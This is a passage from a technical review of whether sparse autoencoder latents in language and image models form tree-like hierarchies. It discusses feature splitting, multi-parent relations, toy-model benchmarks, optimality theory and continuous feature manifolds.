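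The last three columns count features whose exact parent set the method recovered. The zeros for two parents occur because those methods allow each feature only one parent. Tree SAE's other failures are hard to interpret because it missed more than half of the features, but HSAE found nearly all of them and still got most of the single parents wrong. AG-SAE also rejected all 32 false relations planted in the data, such as links to grandparents or to features that were only correlated. The true relations in the data are the kind AG-SAE is designed to detect, so its perfect score mainly shows that it can find such relations where they exist.

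### The graph for Gemma

On layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, with text from the general MiniPile collection, most latents stay outside the graph.

| Position in the final graph | Latents | Share of active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 19,912 | 64.82% |
| Root (children but no parent) | 3,715 | 12.09% |
| One parent | 5,421 | 17.65% |
| Several parents | 1,670 | 5.44% |

Of the 7,091 latents with a parent, 23.55% have more than one. Training with the graph doesn't seem to have caused this, since the proportion was already 25% (782 of 3,125) in the initial graph, before refinement. The refinement rounds more than doubled the number of relations but hardly changed the proportion.

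The final graph has 9,192 edges. In it, 1,239 children have two parents and 431 have three, so leaving each child with only one parent would require deleting 2,101 edges, or 23%. The simpler comparison with the largest possible forest doesn't detect these extra parents, because the graph has so many roots that it has 1,613 fewer edges than that forest.

However, only about 72% of this graph's edges run from a narrower SAE to a wider one, as in feature splitting, while 28% run the other way and 0.3% stay within one SAE. Latents in the widest SAE are the most useful here, because almost all their parents must come from narrower SAEs. The table shows what percentage of latents with at least one parent have more than one, including results for biomedical abstracts from PubMed and for another model.

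| Width of the child's SAE | Gemma 2 2B, MiniPile | Gemma 2 2B, PubMed | Qwen3.5 2B, MiniPile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 48.3% | 49.4% | – |
| 4,096 | 29.2% | 29.9% | – |
| 8,192 | 22.8% | 25.6% | – |
| 16,384 | 18.9% | 20.7% | 45.3% |
| 32,768 | – | – | 24.3% |
| All | 23.6% | 24.8% | 32.8% |

The share is between 19% and 24% for the widest SAEs, which is the closest figure here to the share of matched latents with several parents in a match graph. It is much higher at the narrow end, where nearly all parents come from wider SAEs. Position in the series may matter more than width itself. At 16,384 latents, the share is 18.9% for Gemma, where this is the widest SAE, and 45.3% for Qwen, where it is the narrowest. One explanation is that narrow latents mix several features that wider SAEs represent separately, as Peng and colleagues argue, so the wider latents would look like joint parents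 of the narrow one.

Only 20% of the latents in Gemma's widest SAE have a parent. The 80% without one aren't directly comparable to the 43% of GPT-2 latents that are unmatched, because AG-SAE's conditions are much stricter than a single cosine cutoff. Those conditions also exclude pure compositions such as "blue square", which appear in a match graph as shared children.

Shen and colleagues describe in detail one latent with three parents, which they chose because its vocabulary is easy to interpret. It fires on mentions of appellants in court cases. Its parents fire on appellate expressions, on forms of "appeal" and "appellant", and on terms for parties to a lawsuit. The child fires on 484 inputs and all three parents fire together on 448, with 442 inputs in common. No single parent predicts the child nearly as well, since the child fires on at most 38% of the inputs where any one parent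 does.

On held-out text, the three parents together explain 55% of the child's contribution, the best pair 45% and the best single parent 25%. A tree could keep only one parent, so it would lose more than half of what the three explain. But two of the three parents have closely related meanings, so this is a less clear example of crossing categories than colour and shape.

### How many extra parents are spurious

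Shen and colleagues tested the relations on text not used in training or in building the graphs. Their predictive test fits one coefficient per parent and then predicts the child's contribution on the new text. A set of parents passes if it predicts the contribution better than no parents, any smaller set it contains, and other sets of the same size, by at least 0.001 of the child's squared contribution.

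| Source of the relations | One parent: pass | Several parents: pass |
|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | 99.75% | 97.00% |
| Ordinary SAEs, graph built afterwards | 71.50% | 32.63% |
| Matryoshka SAE, graph built afterwards | 60.38% | 35.38% |
| HSAE | 92.88% | – |
| Tree SAE | 24.63% | – |

The figures for ordinary SAEs are the most relevant to feature splitting. The graph for these SAEs connects latents whose scaled masked cosine is above 0.6 and keeps at most three parents per child. About two thirds of its multi-parent relations fail, so part of the apparent multi-parent structure is spurious.

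Suppose 30% of the matched latents in such a graph have several parents. Removing the relations that fail the test would lower that share to about 16%. The correction could be smaller, because half of the multi-parent relations tested have three parents, and these may fail more often than pairs. It could also be larger, because some of the failed relations probably contain one good parent and would become single-parent relations. Failing the test doesn't show that a child belongs in a tree, because a different pair of parents might have passed.

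AG-SAE's own pass rates are less informative because the test closely resembles the rule AG-SAE uses to select parents. Comparing two selection rules on the same dictionary is more useful. When Shen and colleagues chose edges one at a time, 34.80% of the multi-parent sets passed. When they chose whole sets, using the same latents, 66.13% passed. Training the dictionary further and then building a new graph added another seven percentage points.

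They also had a language model judge whether the descriptions of parents and children fit together, and checked again that the child adds something beyond its parents. About 65% of AG-SAE's multi-parent relations passed all three tests, compared with 74% of its single-parent ones. Applying these rates to the whole Gemma graph lowers the share with several parents only slightly, from 23.6% to about 21%.

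Tree SAE did well on the probe test, so its low score here needs a different explanation. In one of the GPT-2 Tree SAEs, parents and children with perfect coverage had an average absolute cosine of 0.044 between their decoder directions. At that cosine, a parent can explain only about 0.2% of its child's contribution, so it can beat other candidates only by a small margin. Even a sound relation within one dictionary can therefore fail. This may also explain why so few of AG-SAE's edges are within one SAE.

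### Graphs for image encoders

Grandien and colleagues looked for hierarchies in SAEs trained on three image encoders: CLIP (which learns from captioned images), DINOv2 (which learns from images alone), and the image representations inside Gemma 4 E2B. Each SAE has about 6,144 latents, and each parent and child come from the same SAE. Most of these SAEs have no built-in parent assignments, so the researchers built a graph after training. The graph links a parent to a child if at least 90% of the child's total activation falls on images where the parent is active.

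They then removed latents that fired on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images, parents whose children made up 5% or more of the dictionary, and small isolated families. Finally, they removed direct links to grandparents. These are the average results for CLIP over three training runs, with the parents per child calculated from their counts.

| Type of SAE | Latents in graph | Edges | Parents per child | Latents below the second level |
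|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3,011 | 1.5 | 80 |
| Groups with separate sparsity weights | 974 | 2,641 | 3.2 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested sizes | 1,012 | 1,683 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 6,170 | 2.1 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 1.0 | 0 |

Leaving each child in the TopK graph with one parent would mean deleting roughly 1,050 edges. The graph's excess of 892 edges over a forest understates the number of extra parents because it doesn't account for the graph's roughly 161 roots. TopK SAEs average a similar number of parents per child on the other encoders, about 1.4 for DINOv2 and 1.7 for Gemma 4.

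Most of the graphs are also shallow. In the TopK graph for CLIP, only 80 latents lie below the second level, so the typical structure is a set of broad latents with overlapping lists of children. The Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity levels is the main exception. But around 1,700 of its latents each fire together with a sibling on more than half of the images that activate either one, so some of its extra edges may come from near-duplicate latents.

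H-SAE, a different design from HSAE, shows that a dictionary can form a perfect forest without its children being more specific than their parents. Its structure of 361 parents with 16 children each is fixed before training. Grandien and colleagues test specificity by comparing how similar the images that activate each latent are. The child is more specific on 94% of edges in the established ImageNet hierarchy, but on close to 0% in H-SAE. The researchers attribute this mainly to the quality of the child latents, many of which have no clear meaning, rather than to the imposed structure itself.

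Ordinary TopK SAEs did well on this measure and on the similarity of siblings, but less well on activation strength. A more specific child should usually come with strong evidence for its parent, yet many parents' activations weakened as their children's activations strengthened. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption.

The encoder also influences which latents are grouped together. In one graph for CLIP, a "pool" latent has children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. These look quite different, but several of them share a word in their captions. The relation is real in that CLIP places the images close together, although few people would group billiards with fishing ponds.

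### How the rules shape the counts

The number of parents depends heavily on what a second parent has to achieve. The AG-SAE and TopK graphs differ in almost every rule.

| | AG-SAE on Gemma 2 2B | TopK SAE on CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Where relations run | Almost all between SAEs | Within one SAE |
| Required coverage | 40% by all parents together | 90% by each parent |
| Must each parent improve the explanation? | Yes | No |
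| Most parents allowed | 3 | No fixed limit |
| Latents with a parent | 23% | 32% |
| Parents per child | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The TopK rule can count redundant parents. If a dictionary has two similar latents for animals, a latent for dogs can pass the coverage test with both. AG-SAE removes many such cases by comparing whole sets, but its cap of three parents may leave out some parents, since 431 latents have reached it.

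AG-SAE's requirement that an extra parent raise the score by 0.001 is also weaker than it looks. A new parent that is perpendicular to the others and fires at the best strength raises the score by the square of its cosine with the child, so a cosine of 0.032 is enough. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have cosines of about 0.021, so an almost unrelated latent could meet the requirement. The other conditions give some protection, because the set of parents must also beat every alternative of the same size and its members must fire together on many of the child's inputs. Repeating the analysis with larger margins would show how many of the 1,670 multi-parent latents depend on such small gains.

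The same rules can also leave latents isolated. If a latent has a near copy in another of the four SAEs, the copy will usually score higher than any broader latent. The copy can become the latent's parent if it adds enough to the reconstruction. Otherwise, it still counts as a competing set and can block every other single parent. Some of the 65% of latents that are isolated may therefore have broader relatives that the graph doesn't link them to.

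Grandien and colleagues tested how several of their own choices affect the graphs. Raising the coverage cutoff shrinks the graphs, noticeably at very high values, but the ranking of the SAEs stays much the same. Removing the pruning steps makes some graphs larger and their latents less coherent. Changing the similarity score can have a larger effect. For Matching Pursuit SAEs on CLIP, coverage gives an empty graph, while masked cosine gives one with about 504 latents. The children in the masked cosine graph are mostly no more specific than their parents, so the extra edges are poor evidence of a hierarchy.

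The researchers regard the best way to extract a graph as an open question. Their three training runs give similar numbers of edges. In the TopK graph for CLIP, the count varies by only about 77 around its average of 3,011. The amount of sharing is therefore stable across seeds, but checking whether the same children share the same parents each time would require matching the latents between runs and comparing their parent sets.

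## What the graph shows about hierarchy in the activations

Even a match graph that passes every control describes only the dictionaries. To learn something about the activations from it, we need to know whether hierarchical activations reliably produce tree-like graphs and whether other activations produce different ones. Researchers can test this with artificial data, where they choose in advance whether the features form a tree.

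### Trees that ordinary SAEs break up

Nabeshima, who traced the TinyStories lineages, also built a toy model with a known tree. Each feature has its own direction in a 30-dimensional space, perpendicular to all the others, and a strength close to one. A child feature can be present only when its parent is. Even with exactly as many latents as features, an ordinary SAE didn't recover the tree, because its parent latents stopped firing where their children fired. A Matryoshka SAE recovered it in most runs, and in the others typically only one latent was wrong.

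This absorption helps a match graph built from decoder directions find the edge between parent and child, because an absorbing child's direction includes the parent's. If the wider SAE had recovered the child feature perfectly, the child would be perpendicular to the narrower SAE's parent latent and would count as unmatched. Decoder cosine therefore finds fewer edges in a tree of perpendicular features when the wider SAE recovers those features more accurately. Activation coverage would find the edge in both cases, as long as the narrower SAE's parent latent fires on every input where the parent feature is present.

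*Broken Latents*, a forum post by researchers who had earlier described absorption, describes an SAE with eight latents trained on four independent features with no hierarchy, each present on 20% of inputs. Two of the four spare latents died. Another duplicated an existing latent, and the last fired in place of two features' separate latents when those features happened to occur together. In a match graph with a narrower SAE that has one latent per feature, the duplicate would create a split and the combined latent would be a shared child, with a cosine of 0.71 to each parent. A tied SAE, which uses the same weights for its encoder and decoder, learned the four features correctly, and its spare latents died.

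Another experiment in the post suggests that a match graph can reverse a hierarchy. A tied SAE has five latents for 20 features. One general feature (strength 8) is present whenever either of two specific features (strengths 15 and 13) is. The SAE is more likely to represent frequent, strong features, so it has latents for the two specific features but not for the general one, and it mixes part of the general feature into both. If a wider SAE had a latent for the general feature, that latent would look like a shared child of the two specific ones. If each specific latent contained all of the general feature, the cosines would be about 0.47 and 0.52, which would pass the Gemma cutoff of 0.4 but not a cutoff of 0.7.

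*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) scales these tiny toy models up to 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of those features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, where each parent has up to four children and only one child can be present at a time. Random correlations link features across the whole set. The best SAE, a Matryoshka SAE with 4,096 latents, reached an average F1 score of about 0.88 for detecting the feature that each latent matches best. Linear probes trained on the true feature labels scored 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The two scores don't cover exactly the same features, but the gap suggests that the activations contain information that the SAEs fail to separate.

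The benchmark would be good for calibrating a match graph, since users can change any part of the data. One could train SAEs of several widths on data with the trees and on data without them, then count splits and shared children in both. If the counts were similar, the same counts from a language model would be weak evidence about hierarchy in its activations.

### When the data make almost no difference

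Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, directly varied the amount of hierarchy in the data. The data contain 256 features in 64 dimensions, arranged in 128 pairs. In a chosen fraction of the pairs, one feature can be present only when the other is. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs under a protocol fixed in advance, then another 3,300 with a faster optimiser, covering widths of 128, 256 and 512, five sparsity penalties and eleven levels of nesting.

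None of the 3,500 SAEs recovered the full set of features, and none had a latent that merged two features under the study's definition. In the main runs, the median feature had a cosine similarity of only about 0.47 to 0.73 with its closest latent, even though reconstruction was nearly perfect. The amount of nesting hardly mattered. Splits, defined as two latents with a cosine of at least 0.95 to the same feature, appeared only at width 512.

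If SAEs for language models behaved like this, we could learn almost nothing about hierarchy from the shape of a match graph. But the SAEs in this experiment are unusually dense. In the main runs at width 256, an average of 75 to 123 latents were active per input, although each input contained only about four to eight features. By comparison, the 768-latent SAE for GPT-2 has about 35 active latents per input. Nested features were also rarer than the others, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of nesting from that of frequency.

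SAEs can also recover features poorly when the data has no hierarchy. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions, and gives the SAEs the correct width and number of active latents. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. TopK SAEs recovered nearly all of them in one version of the data. A strange-looking graph may therefore reflect the type of SAE more than the activations, so researchers should repeat their counts with a second type.

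### Why training favours a split

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, works out which latents can coexist in an optimal dictionary. The theory assumes decoder directions of length one, activations that are never negative, a penalty on their total size, and an ideal encoder. It gives a condition that every latent must meet in relation to all the others. For two latents $d$ and $e$ whose decoder directions are at an angle $\theta$, it reduces to

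$$\min_{x:\,f_d(x)=0}\left(\frac{f_e(x)}{\mu_e}-1\right)\;\le\;-\cos\theta\;\le\;\max_{x:\,f_d(x)=0}\left(\frac{f_e(x)}{\mu_e}-1\right)$$

Here $\mu_e$ is the average activation of $e$ over all inputs, including those where it is zero. The minimum and maximum run only over inputs where $d$ is inactive.

Let $d$ be the "math" latent and $e$ the "algebra" latent. If "algebra" is active only where "math" is, both bounds are −1, so $\cos\theta$ must be 1. An optimal dictionary therefore can't give the two latents different directions, however different their meanings are.

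Splitting "math" into "algebra" and "geometry" solves this if the two never occur together. When "algebra" is inactive, "geometry" is sometimes inactive too, which gives a lower bound of −1. If "geometry" is active on a share $q$ of all inputs, always with the same strength, the upper bound is $1/q - 1$. When $q$ is at most one half, the upper bound is at least 1, so every angle is allowed. Absorption produces the same kind of solution, with "algebra" and "math except algebra" as the two alternatives.

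An SAE trained this way tends to lack nested latents even if the model has nested features. Perfect activation coverage is still possible between SAEs of different widths because they don't share a loss, which is a good reason to look for hierarchy across widths instead of within one dictionary.

Dorrell tested the condition on an ordinary SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and found no violations among 14 million ordered pairs, formed from about 3,700 of the more active latents. Violations did appear on text unlike the training data, such as French Wikipedia and computer code, so the condition does not hold automatically, but it is easy to satisfy. If two latents have perpendicular directions, it takes only one input where $e$ fires without $d$ and $e$'s activation is at least $\mu_e$. For a latent that fires on 1% of tokens, $\mu_e$ is about 1% of its usual strength when it fires. The test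 therefore rules out perfect nesting in these pairs, but a parent could still be active on 99% of its child's inputs.

The theory also predicts that splitting continues as width grows. As with the blue square, one new latent can replace two active ones at a lower penalty. With enough latents, the best dictionary therefore has a separate latent for each direction in which the data lie, measured from the SAE's offset, whether or not the data are hierarchical. GPT-2's widest SAE is far from this limit, since it still has about 44 active latents per token. Even so, further splitting isn't evidence of further levels in the model. Shi and colleagues make the same point in their survey.

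Peng and colleagues start from different assumptions and reach nearly the opposite prediction. In their theory of atomic features, a dictionary can use up to a fixed number of latents per input with no penalty on their strength, so a large enough dictionary should have latents for both parents and children. They tested this on hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. At every level, latents matched the known categories best at one of the two largest widths, 65,536 or 131,072. The two theories are compatible because they describe different training objectives. Since the objective can affect whether a parent latent appears, a missing parent can't be attributed to the model alone.

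### A tree without a hierarchy

The opposite mistake is to infer a hierarchy from a tree-like graph. Quantisation, which rounds a continuous quantity to one of a few values, gives an example. Suppose a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With $n$ allowed values, the best quantiser divides the interval into $n$ equal cells and rounds each number to the midpoint of its cell. The mean squared error is $1/(12n^2)$, so adding cells always reduces it. A match graph between a coarse quantiser and a finer one can link each coarse cell to every fine cell that overlaps it.

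Going from two cells to four gives a perfect forest, because each half contains exactly two quarters. Going from two to three does not, because the middle cell runs from 1/3 to 2/3 and lies half in each old cell, so it has two parents. Both cases divide the same numbers, which are ordered but have no hierarchy.

In general, going from $m$ cells to a larger number $n$ creates $m - g$ shared children, where $g$ is the greatest common divisor of $m$ and $n$. The coarse quantiser has $m-1$ internal boundaries, of which $g-1$ coincide with fine boundaries. The remaining $m-g$ boundaries each cut through a different fine cell, making it a shared child.

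| Coarse cells | Fine cells | Ratio | Fine cells with two parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 of 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 2 of 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 3 of 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.33 | 2 of 10 |

This is only an analogy for an SAE, which can represent a value by activating several latents at different strengths. The number of latents for a concept also doesn't grow in proportion to the SAE's width. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the number of latents for San Francisco rose from one to two when the dictionary grew about fourfold, then from two to eleven when it grew by another factor of more than eight.

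The ratio of widths could affect how tree-like a graph looks. The GPT-2 series, the pair of Gemma SAEs used for stitching and the four dictionaries in HSAE all double in width at each step. Doubling favours a tree when features divide a continuous quantity into intervals, because each interval can split in two. A study could test this effect by adding a dictionary 1.5 times as wide as the narrowest one. If shared children were much more common there than after a doubling, some of them would probably come from dictionaries cutting continuous quantities in different places.

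Doubling the number of cells doesn't guarantee nesting either. The ends of an interval fix the positions of its cells, but a circle has no ends, so two quantisers can start dividing it at different points. If one divides a circle into $m$ equal arcs and the other into $2m$, with an arbitrary offset between them, half of the finer arcs overlap two coarser ones.

### Continuous shapes in activation space

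Circles matter because language models seem to represent some concepts as continuous shapes, called feature manifolds. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) find curved arrangements of ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, with similar meanings close together. When they moved activations gradually from the centre of one concept to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly, so at least some of these shapes affect what the model does.

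Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle. Dictionaries with 4, 8 and 24 latents covered it with shorter and shorter arcs, and the loss kept falling slightly for dozens of latents. If the decoder directions in each dictionary are evenly spaced around the circle, they are 90 degrees apart with four latents and 45 degrees apart with eight. At a cutoff of 0.7, a parent matches every child within about 46 degrees. Going from four latents to eight therefore gives each child one parent at almost every offset between the dictionaries, so the graph looks like a forest. Going from eight to 24 gives every child at least two parents, so the graph of the same circle no longer looks like a forest.

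Covering continuous shapes can also use up a dictionary's latents. In the model that Michaud and colleagues adapt, the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features with at least one latent in a dictionary of width $N$ grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

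With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the width would add about 66% more features instead of 100%. In one of the simulations, where the most common feature is a continuous shape and the rest are ordinary, an SAE with 100 million latents finds only 3 million features.

They don't know whether real SAEs behave like this. When they let the points vary in their distance from the centre, the loss levelled off early and the SAEs stopped dividing the shape into smaller pieces. In GPT-2, Bussmann and Leask found no match for 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) after the first doubling, which also suggests that finer division of continuous shapes doesn't dominate in narrow dictionaries. New latents on an already covered circle would mostly point close to old ones and count as matched. The argument is weaker for shapes with many dimensions, which leave more room between neighbouring latents.

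### Days and years in GPT-2

The weekday latent in the 768-latent GPT-2 SAE is a useful test because days are distinct categories with a cyclic order. By width 49,152, this latent has split into single-day and multi-day latents. *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream SAEs* (2024) extends this to width 98,304, where ten latents respond to weekdays. Seven fire on one day each, and three fire on all seven.

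A match graph could be a perfect tree, with the original latent as the only parent of all ten, even though three of the ten children aren't narrower than their parent. The tree also wouldn't show that the days follow one another, but the similarities between siblings could. Suppose each day has a cosine of 0.8 with the weekday latent, and the rest of its direction points to a corner of a regular heptagon, in weekly order. The cosine between two days is then 0.86 if they are neighbours, 0.56 if they are two days apart and 0.32 if they are three days apart. If the days were instead seven unordered categories with the same average direction, the parent-child edges would be the same, but every pair of days would have a cosine of 0.58.

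Calendar years fit a tree less well. Only the largest SAEs have more than a few single-year latents. Most year latents fire on a range of years or on patterns such as the starts and ends of decades. These groups overlap, so a latent for the year 2000 could have one parent for the years around it and another for the turn of a decade. The year latents together form an ordered curve, which describes them better than a set of branches would.

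### What co-activation can tell

Measuring how often children fire together seems an obvious way to distinguish alternatives from points on a continuous shape. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom did this for pairs of latents within the GPT-2 SAEs, at widths from 768 to 49,152. Many pairs fire together less often than independent latents would, and a small number more often. As width grows, the rate at which latents fire on the same token falls steadily, and groups of latents that often fire together become smaller. Wider dictionaries therefore look more like sets of alternatives.

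Children could fail to fire together because of training rather than because of the concepts themselves. In experiments with artificial shapes, Bhalla and colleagues changed only the number of active latents and got three different results. With about four active latents, a small group of latents fired together across a whole shape and jointly described each position on it. With fewer, latents covered separate regions and tended not to fire together. With more, many redundant latents fired on each point. They find that SAEs for language models show a mix of these three patterns. Children that never fire together may therefore be pieces of one continuous shape, particularly when L0 is low.

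Activation strengths can also show how two parent latents are related. In a Gemma SAE, Clarke and colleagues found latents for "some of" and "all of" that both fire on phrases such as "most of". As the meaning moves from "many of" to "almost all of", the first latent fires more weakly and the second more strongly. If a wider SAE had a separate latent for "most of", it could be a shared child of the two. Both parents would be active, as with "blue" and "square", but they would be positions on one scale instead of independent attributes.

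The weekday latents in GPT-2's first layer show a different pattern. Seven latents each respond to one day, and an eighth fires alongside them when the token has no space before the day's name. A latent for "Friday" without a space would combine two attributes that can vary independently, the day and the missing space, like the color and shape of a blue square. The eighth latent seems to be another latent for Tuesday when examined alone, and its role becomes clear only when it is examined with the others.

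Ambiguity can also make latents fire together. Clarke and colleagues describe a group of GPT-2 latents for different uses of "how", as in "how are you?" and "how difficult this is". Several fire at once when the context leaves the use unclear. A child that fires on such cases could have two parents because the text has two possible readings, even if no single meaning combines them.

### Explaining a shared child

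A shared child therefore has several possible explanations, and each predicts something different about its parents.

| Explanation | Parents on the child's inputs | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attributes combined | Both fire on nearly all inputs, and their strengths vary independently | Other combinations of the same attributes also have latents |
| A continuous shape cut in different places | They take turns, or one weakens as the other strengthens | The parents change with the seed or the width ratio, but the group still covers the same shape |
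| Correlated features mixed in a narrow SAE | At least one is missing from many inputs | The parents fire on fewer of the child's inputs in text where the features occur separately |
| Noise | No stable pattern | The relation disappears on new text and with new seeds |

Decoder directions alone can't distinguish the first two explanations. If a child and two parents with different directions all lie in the same plane, the child's direction is a weighted sum of the parents' directions, whether the plane contains two attributes or a circle. The angle between the parents helps a little, since independent attributes tend to be nearly perpendicular and neighbouring pieces of a circle can have very similar directions. Activations are more useful. For each shared child, a study could report how often both parents fire on the inputs that activate the child, and how strongly the parents' activations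 correlate on the inputs where both fire.

Shen and colleagues' latent for appellants in court cases has three parents, and all three fire together on 91% of its inputs. The latent is therefore unlikely to simply span categories that exclude one another. But without the correlations between the parents' strengths, we can't rule out that it is a point on a continuous shape.

Bhalla and colleagues point out that many different sets of latents can cover the same shape equally well, so retraining with a new seed may change every latent while the activations stay the same. A parent-child edge that disappears in the new run may therefore come from a real continuous shape. To distinguish this from noise, one can check whether the corresponding groups of latents span nearly the same directions and fire on the same inputs in both runs.

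The most direct test is to change the model's activations without using the SAE. If a model uses a temperature scale, activations halfway between those for "cold" and "hot" should tend to make it predict "warm". Activations halfway between those for two unordered categories, such as "cheese" and "bread", should be more likely to produce a mixture of the predictions for each. To test for a hierarchy, one can add only the direction that several children share and check whether this makes predictions common to all of them more likely without favouring any one child. Shi and colleagues found no study establishing that the split latents reported in GPT-2 Small have distinct causal roles.
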